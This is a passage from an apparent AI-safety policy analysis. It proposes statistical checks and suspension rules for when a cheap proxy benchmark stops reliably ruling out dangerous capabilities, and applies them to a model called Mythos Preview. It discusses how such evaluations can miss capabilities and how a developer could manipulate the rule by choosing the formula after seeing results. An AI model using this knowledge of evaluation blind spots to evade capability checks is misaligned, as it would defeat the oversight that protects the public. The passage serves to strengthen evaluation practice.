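| The proxy score minus the score that other benchmarks predict | Leaked questions or filtered training data | An error larger than 95 percent of older models' errors |
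| Scores on related harmless tasks, such as agentic work, minus the scores that the general index predicts | A new speciality | An upward error larger than 95 percent of older models' errors |
| The gap between the best models' proxy scores | Saturation | A gap no larger than the noise between repeated runs |
| The slope ratio of the general index at several breakpoints | Faster general progress | A ratio above those that past releases showed in their own moment |

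An abnormal result on any of these statistics should lead to more testing rather than immediate suspension, because false alarms would be common. If each of the five independently raised a false alarm at 5 percent of releases, at least one would do so at more than a fifth of releases. Normal results would not prove that the proxy still worked, because benchmarks that are inexpensive to run can miss a new factor.

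Three results should suspend reliance on the proxy:

- A model that the proxy cleared reaches the dangerous level on the harm-relevant task. One such model is enough.
- The new models do better on the harm-relevant task than the formula predicts, by an average of more than one standard error.
- The developer has no harm-relevant results from the past six months, or the new model's general score is well above that of every model with such results.

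The second condition is deliberately sensitive, because a missed shift could let a dangerous model through, while a false alarm requires only a few more trials. In the biology quiz example, the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 0.69, so the average error for two independent models has a standard error of 0.69/√2 = 0.49. If the proxy still worked, the condition would wrongly suspend it about 16 percent of the time. If the new generation had shifted upwards by one standard deviation, the condition would detect the shift about 85 percent of the time. Two models from the same family are not fully independent, so the real false-alarm rate would be higher.

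During a suspension, the developer would no longer treat a low proxy score as evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. It would need direct results from the harm-relevant task, or safeguards strong enough for a model that has the capability. It could return to the proxy after refitting the formula with the new results and correctly predicting the next two models' results.

For Mythos Preview, the rule would have suspended the research tasks, because the formula behind them had no harm-relevant results. The slope ratios of 1.86 and above might also have required more tests, depending on the unpublished results from past releases. Anthropic would then have had to run several problems like the outside tester's, with enough time for the model to finish. The results would have provided a measured comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 to consider alongside the officer's judgement,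 though they would not have settled whether AI was doubling the pace of research.

The developer could easily manipulate the rule if it could choose the formula after seeing the results. It should therefore give its predictions and the data behind them to an outside evaluator before the harm-relevant tests begin. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that a company can give an evaluator this kind of access while keeping most of the evidence from the public.
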